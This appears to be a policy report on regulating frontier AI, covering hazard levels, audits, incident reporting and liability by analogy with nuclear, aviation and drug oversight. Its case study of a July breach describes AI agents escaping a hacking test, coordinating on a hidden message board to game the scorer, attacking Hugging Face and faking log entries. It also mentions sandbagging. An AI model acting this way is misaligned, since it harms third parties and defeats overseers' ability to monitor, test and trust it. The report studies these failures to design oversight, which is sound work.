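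Under the November framework, that institute would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then assess whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before use.

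The framework criticises the current practice of letting each developer decide for itself which models are dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, which set thresholds at which a model's abilities require new safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two levels. A "High" model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could introduce unprecedented ways of causing severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. A common scale would stop a company from lowering a model's level because a competitor had just released something similar.

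The nuclear model works fairly well when the probability of harm is unknown. The Department of Energy puts nuclear facilities in three hazard categories according to how far serious harm could spread if nothing contained a release. Category 1 facilities could cause serious harm beyond the site, while category 3 facilities could cause it only close to the source. To assign a category, officials need to know how much radioactive material is in the building, which they can measure, but not how likely an accident is. Biosafety levels similarly depend on which organism a laboratory handles and what the laboratory does with it.

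To categorize an AI model, an official would have to infer its abilities from evaluations, which show the least it can do. Six months is enough time to write definitions and lists of safeguards, and probably to settle the levels for cyberattacks, where testers have the most experience, but probably not to invent a measure of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly complained that the earlier federal proposal compressed a "multi-year build" into single sentences.

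Officials could follow the biologists and put a new model in a strict category until evidence justified a less strict one. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, and uncertain test results would be a reason for more protection. The rule would also burden developers of harmless models unnecessarily, so it would need a threshold, such as one based on computing power, to exclude most of those models. Moving a model to a stricter category would achieve little once its weights were public.

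## Inspection and audit by outsiders

A company has a reason to assign its own model a low hazard level and to approve its own safety case. An outsider can correct for this, but probably not one who depends on the company for access and hopes for another contract. American industries have organised outside checks in several ways, which differ mainly in who pays, what the checkers can see and who can stop the work.

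| Arrangement | Who pays | What the checkers can see | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors stationed at nuclear plants | Plant owners, through fees to the government | Anything a plant employee can see, at any time | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Checks delegated to aircraft manufacturers | The manufacturer, which employs the checkers | The manufacturer's designs and test results | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
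| Peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Plant owners, through membership fees | Equipment, records and staff during a visit | The plant's owner |
| Supervision of brokers by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Brokerage firms, through fees | A firm's books and staff, on demand | FINRA, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

### Nuclear plants

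The NRC began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and after the Three Mile Island accident it put them at every site. They can watch the control room, walk through the plant and read maintenance records without giving notice. After about seven years the NRC moves them elsewhere so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. A resident inspector cannot order a shutdown but can call officials who can. The plant's owner pays its inspection fees to the government, so it can't dismiss an inspector for finding too many problems.

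INPO is the nuclear industry's own inspectorate. Utilities founded it nine months after Three Mile Island because they realised that an accident at one plant could close all the others. Every two years or so, a team that includes engineers on loan from other plants spends about two weeks at a site and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

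Reviewers who run reactors themselves may notice things that officials miss, but they can do little about a company that ignores them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learnt that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then pressed the owner to change its management, and its top executives soon left. Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, that its peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it.

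American reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and about one by 1990. But resident inspectors, INPO, better training and new safety rules all arrived within a few years of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Inspectors on site can also miss a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The previous autumn, NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced this decision. The owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

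### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

In early designs, the flight-control software involved in both crashes could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did the FAA's checking, and 39% of those who answered reported possible undue pressure.

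The FAA also had the power to ground the 737 MAX and was slow to use it. After the first crash, in October 2018, it estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the problem. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

Delegating checks to manufacturers can work. American airlines had an excellent safety record during decades when manufacturers did much of the checking. Delegation suits parts with established engineering standards, but not new features that only the manufacturer understands. Congress more or less accepted this in 2020, when it restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions about critical new features.

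AI developers do most of their own checking, with far less supervision than Boeing had. They usually choose the tests, run them and decide whether to release the model. Much of what they test is new.

### Brokers and their regulator

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It can demand their records, fine them and expel them from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal to oversee AI in a similar way, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

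FINRA's record is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Nobody knows what the numbers would be without FINRA, so they don't show that it fails. The economists could do the study because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records.

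FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud. FINRA said it had no authority over the part of his business where the fraud took place. The SEC had that authority and received six detailed complaints, but its inspector general found that staff had never properly checked with an outside party whether Madoff's trades had happened. The SEC's public funding and legal authority did not help because its investigators relied on Madoff's own records.

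### What an auditor can check

An auditor of an AI company would have to avoid the same mistake. Suppose a developer promises to test whether its next model can break into computer networks, and to delay the release if it can. An auditor can look for the test in the logs and see whether staff ran it several times and reported only the best result. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights, can show whether the company released the same model it tested. The auditor can also ask the people who approved the release what they knew, and try to break into the servers that hold the weights.

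An auditor can do all this without knowing why the model behaves as it does. Sampling works better for company records than for a model's behaviour, because the company can list its decisions but nobody can list every request a model might receive. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions to release or update models last year and skipped a required test in 10 of them. An auditor who picks 30 of the decisions at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one violation, and one who picks 60 has about a 97% chance. If the company picks the decisions, the sample shows very little. The auditor also needs a way to find decisions missing from the list, such as checking it against a data centre's own record of how much computing power the company used.

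An auditor still cannot certify that the model is safe. If the hacking test misses dangerous abilities, an honest company that ran it perfectly will pass the audit and release a dangerous model. This problem may be getting worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because their behavior is harder to understand.

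### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for such audits. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model, some with fewer safeguards or wider permissions than the public one. Staff may change a filter the day after the audit. A company can also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly.

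The OpenAI incident in July began during an internal test with an unreleased model, so an audit of the company's public products could have been accurate and still missed the danger.

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels require more access and trust the company less:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
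| 2, moderate | Several months at least; internal records, past incidents, and interviews across the company | Careless practice, and favourable results picked from many tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
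| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced ones. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk one of the first audits at level 1. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

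The levels mostly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might confirm that the company's tests gave the results it claimed and that it followed its own release rules. Even at level 3, auditors could miss an unknown weakness in the best alignment methods, which would affect an honest company as much as a dishonest one.

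The higher levels also depend on science that is still missing. Level 2 auditors would look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Level 3 calls for comprehensive interpretability research, which is close to asking auditors to solve a problem that developers haven't solved. The cryptographic records and hardware checks at level 4 are also difficult, but they are computer engineering problems that don't require a theory of how models behave.

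Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that carry out audits or would benefit from demand for them. The paper acknowledges that the cost estimates are very uncertain. Nobody has enough experience with these audits to know how often they would find what the table lists.

### Rules and bills in the United States

California's transparency law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It leaves an important gap because nobody independent checks that a company followed its own process (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

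Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern outside auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Gadinis wrote in September that California had registered the inspectors, but he asked what standard they were supposed to inspect against. A register makes it easier to punish dishonest auditors but doesn't define what auditors should look for.

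The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, calls for outside auditing but imposes no legal duty. Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

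The White House gave the dates later, after a meeting on 3 December. It said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract, but a level 2 audit takes months, so a company could meet the deadline long before its auditor had found anything.

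Most of what is publicly known about the three bills before Congress concerns who would evaluate models and who could block them. The table compares the bills, and the draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, with the existing rules.

| Rule or proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a release | When duties start | Unsolved problem it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | January 2026 | Few, since it mostly requires disclosure |
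| White House Accord | The company and an auditor it hires | The company | 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor | Measuring alignment |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce | Most duties 18 months after it becomes law | Measuring the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not yet law | Predicting behaviour after release from tests |
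| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, in an emergency | Not yet law | Recognising a dangerous model in time |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge | Not yet law | Forecasting a severe harm |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government authorises to check developers against a standard. MONITOR would require approval before release, so it relies most heavily on tests that cannot yet rule out rare, severe harms. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

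SAFE is closest to the nuclear arrangement. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover cases like the July incident. Officials could also require a minimum amount of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would let officials ban fully automated AI research. An examiner can check whether a person approved an experiment, but it is much harder to tell whether the person understood it. A more immediate weakness is that most of the bill's duties would not start until December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once.

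The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version, which requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish information and report incidents. Developers that have at least $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years also need an annual independent audit. That version would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules. An outline from November would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

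The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill in that article's title, shows how easily a definition can leave out the danger that inspired the law. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of very powerful AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

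Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an evaluator who found an imminent severe risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER in its rulemaking and emergency powers. He preferred the draft's provisions on auditors, who would work on a continuing basis and have better access to information. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety.

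### Who pays the auditor

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Critics of AI regulation such as Sacks fear that established companies will use the rules to keep out competitors, and supporters fear that the same companies will get lenient inspectors. An experiment on pollution provides unusually good evidence for the supporters' fear.

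Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. Under the existing arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent teams measured again and found that 59% did.

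For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model. But a second team could repeat an auditor's check of logs, security or test results, which are the things an AI auditor can verify anyway. The trial's result is a strong reason to worry about the White House Accord, under which companies hire their own auditors. Anthropic's draft is only a little better, because an evaluator with a fixed fee can still lose the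 next contract.

Brundage and colleagues propose several of the same protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and would have to wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. They would work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. From level 3 upwards, somebody other than the company would pay them. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its accounts.

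The cost of an audit seems unlikely to keep out competitors if the legislature sets the threshold high enough to exempt small developers. A developer that has spent $1 billion over three years spends about $333 million a year, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3%. The same audit would take a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year.

### Three designs for a regulator

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a new federal agency. He suggests about five members with the power to investigate companies, demand regular reports, impose penalties and issue emergency orders, mostly subject to court review. He leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. Company funding need not be a problem if the law sets the fee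 and the money goes to the government, as it does for the NRC. Licensing is the harder choice because it depends on tests that do not yet exist for the most severe harms, but the commission could do useful work without it.

Sunstein doubts that Congress can still make such an agency independent of the president. Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, builds his own proposal around this problem. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could therefore dismiss an AI regulator's leaders at will. This is a realistic concern for AI companies, since the Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June suspended the company's models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reported.

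Gadinis would instead copy how accounting sets its standards. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write international standards, and for decades it was largely a group of insiders. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it became independent. In 2001 the committee was replaced by a board with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the international standards. A similar AI board would write standards for frontier developers, and auditors would check that developers had met them.

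His history supports a public regulator more than he suggests. The accountants' club reformed because the SEC had something to withhold. An AI standards board would need similar legal backing, such as a rule that no company may sell to the government or release a frontier model without a clean audit. AI researchers also do not agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, whereas accountants agree on how to count cash. A board could start with rules on records, security and the reporting of tests, where there is much less to disagree about.

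The Council on Foreign Relations accepts the FINRA model but wants to change its funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but would not fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Its article compares evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that these members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

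This is the best of the three answers to the question of who pays, but Congress would still have to settle the terms of access. Outside evaluators currently see a model when its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator that depends on the developer's permission has a reason to go easy on it. A body with early access to every company's models would also be an attractive target for spies. Stationing inspectors at the companies would reduce that risk, because the model weights could stay there.

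All of these designs need people who understand frontier models and don't already work for the companies that make them. Ten inspectors at each of the six companies that signed the accord would be only 60 people. The government could afford them even at industry salaries, but it would have to be willing to pay officials far more than it usually does.

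## Reporting, investigating and correcting failures

Inspectors will always miss some problems, as they did at Davis-Besse, so regulators also need a way to learn from failures. Commercial aviation does this unusually well. An American airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately when an accident kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages an aircraft. It must also report certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt and the airline does not know the cause.

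### Near misses and no-blame investigation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

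The FAA then asked pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, removing the names and passing on the lessons. If a pilot files within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, provided the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident. People have now filed more than two million reports. These cannot be used to measure how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many pilots made it and did not report it, but one report may be enough to reveal a confusing chart.

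The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. This separation makes witnesses more willing to talk, and it lets investigators criticise the regulator. In 2019, for example, the NTSB found fault with assumptions about pilots' reactions that the FAA had accepted when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies and pilots can still be punished, but the FAA and prosecutors have to build their own cases.

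The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads aircraft accident investigations and keeps out lawyers and insurers, but the manufacturer's engineers usually help because they know the aircraft best. A full report often takes more than a year, which would be slow for AI, but the board normally publishes the basic facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations at any time.

An AI regulator could copy most of this without any new science. It would need a neutral office to receive reports and a promise not to punish an engineer who admits giving an agent too many permissions. SB 53 instead protects certain employees who report a serious danger, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

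### Medicines and food after sale

Drug regulators collect evidence of harm after a drug is in use, a practice called post-market surveillance, because even large trials are too small to find rare side effects. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that the FDA approved in 1997, occasionally destroyed patients' muscle tissue, which can make the kidneys fail. By August 2001 the FDA had reports of 31 American deaths, and the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the drug. About 700,000 Americans were taking it, so there was roughly one reported death for every 23,000 users. At that rate, there would be an 88% chance of no such deaths in a trial with 3,000 patients.

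Other drugs in the same class can cause the same damage, so the number of deaths alone did not show that cerivastatin was unusual. FDA scientists divided the deaths by the number of prescriptions and got a rate of 3.16 per million, at least 16 times that of any similar drug. They could make this comparison without explaining why cerivastatin was worse.

The withdrawal could have come sooner. Bruce Psaty and colleagues later found in company documents that, within about 100 days of launch, Bayer had received several reports of a dangerous interaction with another drug. More than 18 months passed before the label ruled out the combination. American drug makers must report a serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days even if they doubt the drug caused it, but a regulator still has to notice a pattern in the reports and act on it.

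A company that hosts an AI model can count both failures and uses in its own logs, so in principle it could publish a failure rate for each version. Outsiders cannot count either one. The rate would leave out some harms, such as a security hole in code the model wrote, because they will not appear in the logs.

Food officials can also trace contaminated products. In September 2006 people across the United States fell ill with the same strain of *E. coli*. Patients remembered eating bagged spinach, and codes on leftover bags led investigators to one processing plant, one day's production and four possible fields. The outbreak caused at least 205 illnesses and three deaths. Most food businesses must record who supplied them and whom they supplied, so officials can follow a product in both directions.

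For AI, the equivalent would be a record of which version of a model took an action, with which tools and safeguards, and which businesses rely on that version. A hospital that buys scheduling software may not know whose model the software uses.

### What AI developers must report

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

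| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death from loss of control or from theft or alteration of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and thereby shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to the police or another suitable authority |
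| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; also 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent reports also go to the police or a safety agency |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

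The American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By comparison, a drug company has to report even one unexpected hospital admission. The European definition is broader, and the code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

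An American report can also be very short. California's form requires only the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. This is enough to alert an official but not to explain what happened. New York's office may write rules requiring more detail after an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of an incident.

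Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped California's SB 53, suggested that the state could set up a public AI incident registry like those in aviation and medicine, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Under the law as passed, the public cannot request incident reports, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies. The state's first anonymised summary of the reports is due on 1 January 2027.

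*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi and 12 co-authors published in November, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose what they do, and public bodies check their claims. According to the study, some basic work is still unfinished a year after the law passed. Officials have to decide how to sort incident reports by urgency, and California has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

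### The breach of Hugging Face

The July attack by OpenAI's agents is the most serious publicly documented incident of 2026, but it did not have to appear in those reports. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, and their target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the outside investigators give these dates:

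- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** security staff began investigating an outage that agents had caused. The leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed two days later.
- **11–13 July:** about 700 agents took part in the attack.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without naming a culprit.
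- **19–21 July:** an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports.

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore found the attack first, and could not tell from it whose agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learnt that the agents were its own when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. An agent that breaks out may not carry a label as a bag of spinach does, so tracing it depends on the developer's logs and on someone checking them quickly.

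OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, well before either American deadline would have expired. But almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the public disclosure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. A near-miss system like aviation's would have given the team that saw the message board somewhere to report it in May.

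### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI investigated itself with advice from CrowdStrike, a security company, and also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

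They found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. About 1,200 agents shared ideas on the message board, mostly about how to trick the test's automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of that effort. This account fits OpenAI's figures, which show that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI also found that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

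OpenAI has since required that monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Some of these changes are ordinary management, and none required a full explanation of how the models work.

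An aviation-style investigation would have looked quite different:

| | The July breach | An aviation-style investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI invited the investigators | An independent board investigates without an invitation |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July; the terms excluded its safeguards, its response and its planned fixes | The board follows the causes, including decisions by managers and the regulator |
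| Records | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | The board can demand records and take custody of wreckage |
| The product | Investigators could not run the main model | Investigators can examine and test the parts involved |
| Witnesses | Nine OpenAI researchers | Anyone relevant, under subpoena if necessary |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public | The board decides what to conclude and publishes it |
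| Follow-up | OpenAI decides what to change | The board publishes recommendations, and the FAA must answer them |

METR says that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. But METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements about the draft. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry. The dates covered also excluded late May, when OpenAI might have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

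Legal powers would not have solved every problem. Many transcripts were too long for the investigators to read without AI, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of those that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators found were small and easy to spot. A law could require developers to keep logs where agents cannot reach them, and companies know how to work on that engineering problem.

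Finding out why training produced a model that behaves this way is harder. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need, including being able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigators would also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Air crash investigators can usually rely on an established theory of how metal breaks, but AI investigators might have to do original research.

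### Why the law did not apply

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and nobody died or was injured. The fourth requires deception that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Each of those conditions is open to argument, and a developer would have to investigate the incident before knowing whether the law required a report.

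Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody gets hurt, much as aviation does for flight control failures. The requirement would also cover models that the public cannot use, and officials could demand more detail later. Because a broad rule could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic summaries for less urgent events. OpenAI now supports a stronger Californian law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

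Europe's broader definition might not have covered the breach either. The AI Act governs models that companies put on the European market, but the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public but accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed similar ones, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

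### Failures that nobody can undo

Once a company knows that a hosted model is dangerous, it can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June. This is faster than any food recall, though it may disrupt businesses that depend on the model, which will need an older version to return to. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and ask websites to remove the files, which will not stop anyone who wants the dangerous version.

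When the first accident could be too large to learn from, regulators have to learn from near misses, and someone has to pass the lessons on to operators. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that had designed both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the Three Mile Island operators. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, the same kind of valve stuck open there, and they made the same mistake.

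One of the outside investigators makes a similar point in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the breach a warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but it is a good reason for the law not to wait until somebody dies.

### Liability and insurance

Making a company pay for harm can also lead it to correct its mistakes, and nuclear law shows how far lawmakers can impose such liability without technical understanding. In 1957, the year of the WASH-740 study, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Owners of large reactors had to buy as much insurance as private insurers would sell, then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims could claim no more than the combined $560 million.

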